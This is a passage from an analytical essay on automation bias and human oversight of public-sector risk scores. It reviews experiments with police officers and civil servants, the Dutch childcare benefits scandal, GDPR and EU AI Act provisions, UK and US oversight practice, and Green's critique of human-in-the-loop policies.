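Three null results make it unlikely that people give an algorithm much more authority than an expert in this kind of task, though a small difference is still possible. With equal groups and about half the participants following the prediction, the margin of error for the difference between them would be about 8 percentage points with 605 people and about 5 with the civil servants.

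However, the comparison cannot show that people resist bad advice from a machine. Suppose 100 people see a wrong prediction from an algorithm, another 100 see the same prediction from an expert, and both groups have clear evidence against it. If 60 people in each group follow the prediction, the difference is zero, but the 60 who followed the algorithm still showed automation bias in the usual sense, because they followed a system's output despite evidence that it was wrong. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people treat advice from a machine differently from the same advice from a human expert. That matters to an agency choosing between software and a consultant, but an agency considering giving a score to officials who currently have no advice needs to know how they decide without any.

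In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured automation bias directly. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The 236 cadets from the US Military Academy were less prone to automation bias, and trusted the algorithm more appropriately, than 702 members of the public in nine countries. The researchers think the cadets' training may explain the difference, but they did not randomly assign participants to training. The cadets were also volunteers, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

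### Selective adherence and the childcare benefits scandal

Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype. For example, a school might readily accept a low prediction for a teacher from an ethnic minority but question the same prediction for a teacher from the majority. Reviewers would then catch the tool's mistakes about some people but not others.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found this pattern among the 904 participants in their second experiment. It was no stronger for advice from an algorithm than for advice from an expert, so replacing the software with an expert would not have solved the problem.

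The 1,345 civil servants did not show the pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud and ordered them to repay large sums. The authority had used a risk model to help choose which claims to check, and the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination and algorithmic bias.

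That is plausible, but the experiment could not test it because it had no comparable group of civil servants from before the scandal. Civil servants may always have been less prone to selective adherence than other people, perhaps because of their training. They may also have guessed what the survey was about and answered more carefully than they would at work. A clear result in one sample and an unclear one in another also do not show that the two groups differ.

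Repeating the experiment with civil servants in a country that had no such scandal, or in the Netherlands now, would help separate these explanations. If the civil servants were reacting to the news, selective adherence may have returned as their memory of the scandal faded.

A European Commission experiment suggests that awareness of bias is not always enough. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy to choose between pairs of job or loan applicants. About a third decided alone, another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

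Gaudeul and colleagues told participants given the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how much each characteristic had counted for or against an applicant, so participants could see when a woman lost points for her gender. They still followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, in 55% of cases.

Someone choosing at random between two applicants would agree with the AI half the time, so that figure is less alarming than it sounds. Comparing participants who had advice with those who decided alone is more informative. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, and participants who used the generic AI did not stop it from discriminating. Participants' own preferences affected their choices about as much with AI advice as without it, which is evidence against the idea that advice gives people an excuse to act on their prejudices.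 Everyone who had advice also saw the explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanation made a difference.

### Police officers and advice that matched their judgment

Officials can also favour advice that confirms their professional judgment rather than a stereotype. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested this in *'Just like I thought'* with 124 Dutch police officers. The officers read up to three short scenarios about a burglary, a robbery at a cash machine and a stabbing. In each, they chose between two places to wait for the fleeing suspects, and a mock AI system recommended one of the two. The researchers based the mock system on one that the Dutch police were developing.

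Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed police officers to find out which location most of them would choose. After a cash-machine robbery, for example, officers expected the suspects to escape by car on the highway, so a location by the highway entrance matched their judgment and the other location contradicted it. The AI recommended one or the other at random, with or without an explanation, which gave four combinations. The officers completed 294 scenarios in total and rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7.

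| Recommended location | Average trust without an explanation | Average trust with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted police judgment | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Matched police judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted advice more when it matched what they already thought than when it contradicted it. The difference was 0.38 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62), or about a third of a standard deviation, which is a fairly modest effect. Average trust in the contradictory advice was also above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so Selten and colleagues go too far when they write that officers "only trust" recommendations that confirm their views.

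They also conclude that officers follow advice that confirms their view. The evidence is indirect, because the paper does not report separately how often officers followed matching and contradictory advice. It does report that each extra point of trust raised the odds of following a recommendation by a little over a quarter. On these figures, the extra trust in matching advice would raise the share of officers who follow it only from about 57% to 59%.

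The true difference is probably larger, because many officers would have chosen the matching location anyway. The researchers also had data from officers who chose a location without any recommendation, and comparing them with the other officers would have shown whether the advice changed anyone's choice. The researchers left this group out of the analysis because the planned tests did not need it.

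Selten and colleagues interpret the result as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that supports what one already believes. But an officer without this bias can also have good reason to trust the AI more when it agrees with them. Suppose the officer and the AI each pick the right location 70% of the time, independently of each other. Both are right 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both are wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so when they agree, their shared choice is right about 84% of the time (0.49 out of 0.58). When they disagree, each is right half the time.

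The scenarios had no right answer, so the experiment cannot show bias. Nor can it show whether officers are prone to automation bias, because nobody can say which recommendations they were wrong to follow.

### Why the officers' explanations may have done so little

Selten and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of explanations on trust, which was 0.13 points higher with an explanation (confidence interval −0.13 to 0.40). The experiment therefore cannot rule out an effect as large as that of matching advice. They accept that a bigger study might find a small effect, but doubt that it would matter much in practice.

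The explanations were one sentence long, and some contained only what officers already knew. The explanation for recommending the location by the highway was that robbers often flee by highway, which police officers had themselves told the researchers. The explanation for the other location was a little more informative, namely that the suspects would then be unable to escape into the next town. Trust in contradictory advice rose by 0.25 points when it came with an explanation, while trust in matching advice stayed the same, but the difference between those two changes could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42).

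For *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) interviewed 27 people who built or managed predictive models for public agencies in five countries. One contractor said that a police department, as a customer, was mainly concerned with whether the model would tell officers things they did not already know. An analyst at a tax agency had noticed that people lost faith in a model that left out their favourite warning signs, even before they had looked at how well it performed. An explanation that repeats what officials already believe might therefore please them without being useful.

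### Feeling trust and trusting appropriately

Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, measured how much people trusted a mock predictive-policing system and whether they trusted it only when its advice deserved trust. In each of eight rounds, participants read an officer's notes about an area and picked one of several places to send a patrol. An AI then recommended a place, and they made a final choice. They had three minutes per round, and gained 10 points for a right answer or lost 10 for a wrong one.

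Each participant saw the recommendation with no explanation, a text explanation, a graphic explanation, or both text and graphic. These explanations were much fuller than those in the experiment by Selten and colleagues. They gave the AI's confidence, the main factors and the percentage each contributed, and a similar case from police records.

The researchers ran the experiment with 12 retired Dutch police officers and then with 180 people recruited online who had never worked for the police. They chose retired officers because serving officers were reluctant to take part during the debate about the European Union's AI Act.

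On a scale from −100 to 100, officers who saw both text and graphic rated their trust at 61 on average, compared with 41 for the others. But with 12 officers and four versions, only about three would have seen each version, so one enthusiastic officer could account for much of the gap. The paper calls the increase significant but reports no statistical test. Among the 180 other participants, the type of explanation made no clear difference to trust (p = 0.48), although they rated the graphic and the combined version as more useful than no explanation.

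None of the explanations helped either group follow the AI when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. On average, the officers chose the right place in four of the eight rounds and the other participants in three. The AI was right in four rounds, so the other participants would have done better by always following it. The officer's notes were right in five, so both groups would have done better by relying on the notes alone.

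However, scores depended partly on luck. In three rounds, the researchers had classified the notes and the AI as equally reliable, but only one of them pointed to the right place. In another round, both were wrong. Someone who always followed the more reliable source, and guessed when the two were equal, would have averaged 5.5 right answers. Participants scored well below that, so better explanations could still have helped, but judging the evidence well would not have been enough to score eight.

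Mehrotra and colleagues used four measures of appropriate trust. Two were how often participants agreed with the AI and how often they switched to its choice. Like an agency's override rate, neither shows whether the choices were good. The measure based on whether the AI's recommendations were right or wrong is much more useful.

Participants' comments may partly explain why the explanations did not work. Half of the officers wrote that they had reasoned for themselves before looking at the recommendation. Twelve of the other participants said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they went with the AI because checking it was too much work. For them, a more detailed explanation could have made automation bias worse.

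### What the experiments mean for discretion

In both police experiments, officers relied heavily on their own judgment, whether or not the advice came with an explanation. Selten and colleagues see this as a reason to preserve officers' discretion, since officers may reject faulty advice. But they point out that officers may also reject good advice that conflicts with their prejudices, and will miss a system's errors when they make the same errors themselves.

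However, these officers were not pressed to agree with the advice. They had no default rule, no supervisor counting their overrides and no queue of other cases, so the experiments provide no evidence about what happens when officers are made to rely on advice. Selten and colleagues cite research by Albert Meijer and co-authors, who found that Dutch police treated their predictive-policing system as a "helping hand" while German police had less freedom to depart from a similar one. An explanation might have different effects in those two forces, even if officers understood it equally well.

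The experiments also tested only explanations of a recommendation. These have a built-in limit, for which *Explanations are a Means to an End* gives a mathematical proof. Let *X* be the facts about a case, *Ŷ* the system's prediction, and *Z* an explanation that the system computes from those two. If *R* is the best result that an ideal decision-maker can expect with the information in brackets, then

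*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*)

The explanation gives an ideal decision-maker no new information, because they could have worked it out from the facts and the prediction. It can still help real officials who have overlooked something or cannot see all the facts that the system used. But the same paper cites an analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, about half of which provided explanations. The explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. A complementary explanation, which adds information beyond the score, gives even an ideal decision-maker something new if it includes relevant facts that are not in *X*.

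Average trust is also a poor way to judge an explanation. An excellent explanation might raise an official's trust by 20 points whenever a score is right and lower it by 20 points whenever the score is wrong. But if the scores are right half the time, as the AI's recommendations were in the experiment by Mehrotra and colleagues, average trust will not change, and a study that measures only average trust will show no effect. Mehrotra and colleagues recommend judging public-sector systems by the quality of decisions instead.

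It is hard to know how far results from short, invented tasks apply to real work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias where experts did realistic work. It found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four others, all of which had used experts doing tasks like those in their own jobs. Five of the nine had used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend.

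Experiments with online workers may therefore exaggerate the problem, because people paid by the task want to finish quickly. But some officials also have good reasons to hurry, and an official who has seen a tool get hundreds of cases right may check it less carefully than someone using it for the first time. The police experiments had realistic scenarios and experienced participants, but they could not reproduce the pressure to hurry or the effect of having seen a tool be right many times.

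### A trial of complementary explanations

A better trial would test whether complementary explanations help officials make good decisions and justify them to other people. Researchers could recruit 120 call screeners from several child-protection agencies and have each judge the same 40 closed referrals over four weeks. Experienced workers who had not seen the risk scores would first review the complete files and settle the right decision for each referral. The researchers would drop any case on which these workers could not agree, then choose 28 in which the score pointed to the right decision and 12 in which it did not.

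The researchers would assign the screeners at random to four groups of 30.

| Group | What screeners see besides the referral |
|---|---|
| Score only | The risk score |
| Feature attribution | The score and how much each factor raised or lowered it |
| Extra records | The score and relevant records that the tool did not use, in an ordinary file |
| Complementary explanation | The score and the same records, arranged to show where they support or undermine it |

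The experiment includes the group with extra records because a complementary explanation might help simply by giving people more information. If the two groups that have the records do equally well, an agency could give its staff the records without designing an explanation.

Half of each group would be free to depart from the score, while the other half would have to follow it by default and would need a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. This would show whether explanations still help when overriding the score is harder, which none of the experiments has tested.

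**Decision quality.** The main result would be how often screeners followed the score in the 12 cases where it was wrong. The researchers would also have to report how often screeners followed it in the 28 where it was right, to check that explanations don't just make people doubt every score. If screeners shown only a score followed half of the wrong ones, and decisions by the same screener were modestly correlated (0.1), a trial of this size could probably detect a fall of about 15 percentage points in another group. Detecting a smaller effect, or a difference in how well explanations work under the default rule, would take many more screeners.

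Each screener would justify some of their decisions to a person who has to act on them or may want to challenge them, such as a caseworker or a family's lawyer. That person would say whether they accepted each decision and what they thought it was based on. Assessors who did not know the screener's group would check the facts against the file.

Acceptance alone would be a bad measure of success, because a fluent official can also win support for a mistake. Suppose two groups of screeners each make 80 right decisions and 20 wrong ones. Caseworkers accept 76 of the first group's right decisions and 18 of its wrong ones, compared with 72 and 6 for the second group. They accept more of the first group's decisions overall, 94 to 78, but also three times as many of its mistakes. The second group's justifications are more useful to an agency that wants to catch errors, although the agency would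 have to spend some time defending the eight right decisions that caseworkers rejected.

All the screeners should know from the start that they will have to justify their decisions, since that may change how they decide. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe a follow-up to their earlier work that tests whether people show less selective adherence when they expect to account for a decision. The abstract gives no results. If only the group with complementary explanations had to justify its decisions, any difference between the groups could come from either the explanations or the duty to justify.

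### Allowing for habit

Officials may also respond differently to an explanation once they are used to it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with this problem. They divide the overall effect at a given time into two parts:

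overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is the effect of assistance on someone who first gets it at that time. The habituation effect is the difference between someone who has had it all along and someone who is getting it for the first time. Suppose an explanation at first reduces the share of wrong scores that screeners follow by 10 percentage points, but after a month they have stopped reading it carefully and 7 of those points are lost. The overall effect is then only a 3-point reduction. An agency that knew only the overall figure might drop the explanation, when it would do better to find out why screeners had stopped reading it carefully.

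To measure the two parts separately, Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people assistance throughout the trial and others none, while the rest start or stop receiving it at different times. In the child-protection trial, some screeners could begin with the score alone and get the complementary explanation in the second or third week, while others could lose it in the final week. Their decisions after losing it would show whether they had learned to look for the missing facts themselves or had come to depend on the explanation for them.

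Wang and Baiocchi also show that randomising cases instead of people can give misleading results. If an explanation shows a screener on Monday that a score has left out treatment in another county, the screener may look for the same gap on Tuesday in a case that has no explanation. The explanation would then have improved both decisions, so comparing them would show no benefit. A screener should therefore not switch back and forth between cases with and without explanations. The officers in the experiment by Selten and colleagues could switch from one scenario to the next, although with only three scenarios they had little time to learn.

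### Checking the information before the trial

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers could use old cases to check whether the extra records would add much to what screeners already know. If screeners already find the missing records themselves, the trial would have little point. *Explanations are a Means to an End* recommends this kind of check for explanations.

Some evidence suggests that the approach is worth trying. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) found that people gained more from an AI model when it had more information that they were not already using. But this result concerns the model's predictions, and does not show that officials could use the same information to justify a decision to a caseworker or a court.

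If the explanations in the trial improved the justifications but not the decisions, the explanations might still be worth having, provided caseworkers and lawyers used them to catch mistakes the screeners had missed.

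## Laws that require a human decision

Nobody seems to have run a trial of that kind, but many governments already have laws that depend on officials being able to catch a score's mistakes. Of the 41 documents in Green's survey, 20 restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven say that human involvement must be "meaningful". None of the seven defines that word precisely, but they generally call for an official who can reject the output, understands how the software works, and considers everything relevant to the case.

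### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The article allows such decisions if a contract requires them, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them and protects the person's rights. Public agencies will usually need such a law, which must at least let people ask for a human to intervene, give their side and challenge the decision.

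In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for agencies to avoid these rules by having an official approve each result. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her data. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

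The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) rejected that argument. It held that calculating a score is an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, SCHUFA would not have to explain the refusal because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score. Supervisors in Allegheny County were in much the same position as the bank when they had to justify an investigation to a caseworker.

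Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the ruling depends on a finding of fact. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. An agency's overall override rate does not measure how often a bad score leads to refusal. Suppose a score marks 100 of 1,000 benefit applicants as high-risk, and officials refuse 98 of them, along with 180 of the other 900 for unrelated reasons. The officials have departed from the score in 182 cases, or 18%, which makes them look fairly independent even though they refused 98% of the high-risk applicants.

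The test is also the same whether officials follow the score out of trust, carelessness or pressure. That makes sense for a rule about the rights of the person affected, who needs an explanation in all three cases. But an agency would not learn what to fix from a finding against it.

It is less certain how far the ruling applies to government agencies. The gap in protection arose because one company produced the score and another used it. An agency that calculates its own scores can explain them, so a court might look only at the official's final decision. Even then, the official's signature alone may not be enough. Green quotes guidance from European data-protection authorities that human oversight must be more than "a token gesture". A separate EU directive with similar restrictions covers criminal law enforcement.

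### Article 14 and automation bias

The EU's AI Act goes further by explicitly mentioning automation bias. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee those systems to understand their limits, interpret their output, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation. Those people must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the output too much.

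Warning people about automation bias does not reliably reduce it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), a guide for the British public sector, reports more hopeful evidence from simulated trials, in which warning judges that criminal risk tools were fairly inaccurate seemed to counteract some of the bias. Such a warning is about the tool in use, so it is more helpful for deciding when to be suspicious than a general reminder that people trust machines too much.

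*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the act's focus on suppliers neglects two causes of the bias, design and context. A supplier does not control, for example, how many cases an agency gives each official. The analysis also argues that the duty to enable awareness of the bias will be hard to enforce. An inspector can check whether a manual covers automation bias, but can hardly check whether an official had it in mind when deciding a case.

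Article 14 does even less about enforced reliance. It requires that officials be able to override an output, but it doesn't limit how much trouble an override may cause them. A default rule like Allegheny County's would probably comply, since a supervisor can always depart from it.

The duties for high-risk systems do not bind agencies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates.

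| Type of system | Date the duties apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III of the act, including many in policing and migration | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that are already in use when the duties start | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

An agency that introduces a scoring tool in November 2027 could therefore use it until August 2030 without meeting Article 14, as long as it doesn't change the tool's design. The GDPR applies in the meantime. The July regulation also weakened a duty that already applied to every organisation using AI. They previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now only have to take measures to support staff in learning about it.

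### Fettering discretion in UK law

Under British administrative law, if Parliament gives a power to a minister, the minister or the department's staff must make the decision themselves. They unlawfully "fetter" their discretion if they apply a policy or a computer's output without considering the individual case. They improperly delegate the decision if they leave it to someone the law has not authorised, such as the company that wrote the software.

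Zerilli and colleagues argue that automation bias can lead officials to do either. An official who ignores signs of a mistake may never give the case the attention the law requires. They conclude that uncritical reliance on an algorithm "probably" breaches these rules.

Automation bias comes in degrees, so it may not always count as fettering an official's discretion. An official who approves a recommendation without opening the file has plainly not considered the case. If the official reads the file but gives the score too much weight, a court might be reluctant to call that fettering, because the official did consider the case, though badly.

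One advantage of the rule over Article 14 is that it also covers pressure at work. A clerk who distrusts the software but has no time to read the file has not considered the case either, and a manager who tells staff always to follow the score is clearly fettering their discretion. But the rule works only after a decision has been made, one case at a time, and the person affected has to show what the official did or failed to do. Agencies hold most of the evidence, such as how long staff had the file open and how often they accepted recommendations.

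The argument also has little support in case law. Zerilli and colleagues examined France, Germany, the United States, India, Australia and Canada, and found that automation bias had not been a major procedural fairness concern in any of them. They expect more litigation about public algorithms in general.

Zerilli and colleagues advise agencies to vet software against a checklist before buying it. One item would bar staff from interfering with the machine's output, which seems to conflict with the rule against fettering officials' discretion. They intend this item for parts of a task that the machine clearly does better than staff. An agency might be able to stop a call screener from editing a risk score of 18, but the screener would still need to be free to decide that the family does not need a visit.

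### The Home Office's recommendation tool

The UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends cases for officials to act on. According to Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained the training materials, the tool's recommendations cover deportations, the conditions of immigration bail, and cases under the scheme that lets EU citizens stay in Britain after Brexit.

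IPIC may not produce risk scores in the strict sense. The Home Office described the tool to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator for data protection and freedom of information, which ruled on what the ministry had to disclose (ICO, 2024). The ministry said that IPIC uses "business rules" to select records that meet certain conditions and list them in order of priority, and that it is not trained on data and does no profiling. The ministry also said that IPIC does not make automated decisions, because a member of staff accepts or rejects each recommendation.

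Privacy International says the design of the Home Office's immigration recommendation tools pushes staff towards acceptance, because officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. This is the group's interpretation of Home Office documents. It attached redacted reference manuals for caseworkers and managers to its *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025). The Home Office told the ICO that there are "no targets on levels of accept and rejects".

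Even if both statements are true, officials could still feel pressed to agree. Suppose a caseworker has 60 recommendations to review in a seven-hour day. Accepting one takes five minutes, and rejecting one takes 15 because it requires an explanation. Accepting all 60 would take five hours, and the other two hours leave enough time to reject 12 of them instead. If 20 of the recommendations are wrong, the caseworker must accept eight of those or leave work unfinished, even if no manager has set a target.

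That would not make the tool unlawful, since officials may reject as many recommendations as they like. But if officials don't record their reasons for accepting a recommendation, a court has little evidence for judging a person's claim that nobody considered their case.

People affected by the tool may struggle to find out how it selected them. In November 2024, the ICO decided that the Home Office could withhold details of the business rules to protect immigration controls. Privacy International made its complaint in August 2025, and the ICO does not appear to have announced a decision. It is also unclear whether the Home Office has since changed the tool or whether staff still use it.

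### Human review as an exemption in the United States

US federal agencies can use human review to avoid other safeguards. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must assess the AI's effects, train staff adequately and let people appeal, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements.

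The Department of Homeland Security, which runs immigration enforcement, has not classed several of its tools as high-impact, even though the policy presumes that they are. The department says it does not fully rely on the AI because a person reviews the output before anyone acts, according to *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026), an opinion article by an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward.

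One of the tools is a surveillance tower that monitors the border and alerts agents when it detects something likely to be a person. The department says the AI "merely alerts" agents when something it can recognise comes into view. Froude responds that people cannot review an output independently once they have seen it, because it has already influenced them. She adds that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

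Her point about influence is too broad. Every piece of information affects the person who reads it, so by that standard almost any software an agency uses would be high-impact. Her point about dependence is stronger. If the tower misses someone, no alert reaches an agent who might correct the mistake, and an alert alone may bring armed officers to the spot. However, an agent who arrives can see whether anyone is there, which is a better check than most officials have on a risk score. The alert may therefore be a principal basis for sending agents but not for an arrest. Froude argues that even an encounter with agents can significantly affect a migrant's rights.

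The department's reasoning, as Froude reports it, also seems to use the wrong test. The policy's test is whether the output is "a" principal basis for a decision, so there can be others. An officer who relies half on an AI's output and half on a witness does not fully rely on the AI, but the output is still a principal basis for the decision. Records of how often agents act without an alert, and how often they disregard one, would be more useful than a statement that someone reviews the output.

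The exemption also undermines the human check that justifies it. The department avoids the safeguards because its staff check the output, but those safeguards include adequate staff training. The policy may therefore leave training optional for the staff who check the tools that depend most on human review.

Human review also requires staff, and some agencies have lost many of theirs. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts and said "we just don't have the resources anymore". *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that he was discussing AI agents that work on the department's computer systems, not decisions about benefits or families. He would give those agents minimal privileges and monitor them continuously. At the same event,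 an adviser at Customs and Border Protection favoured keeping people involved.

Rojas was at least open about the problem. An agency that loses a third of its reviewers but keeps the same number of cases can still report that a person reviews every one, even though each case gets less attention.

### Green's case against human oversight

Green thinks such policies fail even when agencies have enough staff. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their employees, and then ask the same employees to find its mistakes. Green argues that finding the mistakes is harder than making the prediction.

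Green thinks the usual ideas of meaningful oversight do not solve this. Officials in most high-stakes settings can already override the algorithm, but they tend to do it badly. Explanations can make people trust wrong outputs more. Telling people to weigh all relevant factors does not stop them from focusing on those the algorithm emphasises. Article 14 relies on the same ideas, since it requires that people be able to override and interpret the system and avoid over-relying on it.

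Green also objects that a promise of human oversight makes flawed tools seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The court still allowed judges to consider the score, as long as it did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the sentence would have been the same without the score. Green calls this circular, because a score that is not allowed to change any sentence is useless.

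The rule is less contradictory than that, because a score could tip the balance in a close case without determining the sentence, just as a character reference might. In practice, judges may not notice how much a score has influenced them, so they cannot reliably say whether it determined the sentence. If the court doubted the tool's accuracy, as Green says, it should have examined that before letting judges see the score.

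Promising human oversight also lets an agency credit its tool for good decisions and blame employees for bad ones. Austria's employment service praised the precision of its algorithm for sorting jobseekers, but when critics objected, it called the algorithm a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. Allegheny County likewise stressed its supervisors' discretion in 2019 while considering how to make them follow its tool more closely.

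These examples show that agencies use human oversight to defend their tools, but nobody has measured whether courts or the public would have rejected the tools without it. The Homeland Security dispute is more direct evidence that oversight makes a difference, because human review is the stated reason for not applying the safeguards there.

### What officials can correct

Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too broad. Screeners in Allegheny County often made up for wrong scores, at least when the scores were too low. Green mentions the study that found this, but contrasts it with research in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgments worse.

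The findings are compatible, because the screeners had information that the faulty tool had missed. An official who sees only the information the algorithm used, and combines it less well, is unlikely to improve on the result.

An official can catch some of a tool's errors even if the tool is the better forecaster overall. Suppose a tool makes 20 mistakes in 100 cases, and an official working alone would make 30. In six of the tool's 20 mistakes, the official knows something decisive that is missing from the data, such as treatment in another county. If the official overrides the tool only in those six cases, mistakes fall to 14. But the official may also override it when the extra knowledge is not decisive, as judges often seem to do.

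A legal right to override a risk score therefore helps a screener who has independent information and the time to use it, but does little for a caseworker who receives a list of names and has five minutes for each.

### Proof before adoption

Green would require an agency to show in advance that it should use an algorithm at all, and that its staff can oversee it. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how far testing has shown the algorithm to be accurate, fair and open to inspection.

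| | Less trustworthy algorithm | More trustworthy algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision needs little discretion** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | The algorithm mostly or entirely decides |
| **Decision needs much discretion** | People decide alone | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

Under Green's proposal, the agency would first test the tool with members of the public, then with practitioners in a laboratory, and would monitor its use after adoption. It would publish its justification, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

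Deciding whether to investigate a family takes a lot of discretion, so this scheme would require evidence that even an accurate score helps staff. The Colorado trial provides some such evidence for one county. The trial of pretrial scores in Dane County found no clear benefit, so under this scheme judges there would presumably have kept deciding without a score.

The evidence from Allegheny County weakens Green's argument more than it weakens the proposal, because the proposal requires proof about each tool and doesn't assume that oversight always fails. But laboratory tests could miss what makes oversight work. The screeners relied on callers, old records and colleagues in the same room, and an experiment with invented families would have left most of that out. A small randomised pilot in a real office would be a fairer test, although the agency would be using the tool on real families before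 it had the proof that Green requires.

Approval would also have to cover the rules for using the tool, because an agency can tighten them without changing the software. Allegheny County has changed its default rules twice. A council might approve a score as advice and later find that staff need permission to ignore it.

An agency can publish a justification without anyone spotting its flaws. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied a Dutch city's public register of its algorithms, focusing on a tool that applies welfare law to help caseworkers decide who qualifies for benefits. They worked with eight people from the city administration, the municipal ombudsmen and civil society groups to identify hazards that the register alone would not have revealed, including wrongful refusals and people being unable to contest them. The study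 is small and the tool does not predict risk, but the findings suggest that a council should hear from the people who handle complaints before it approves an agency's report.
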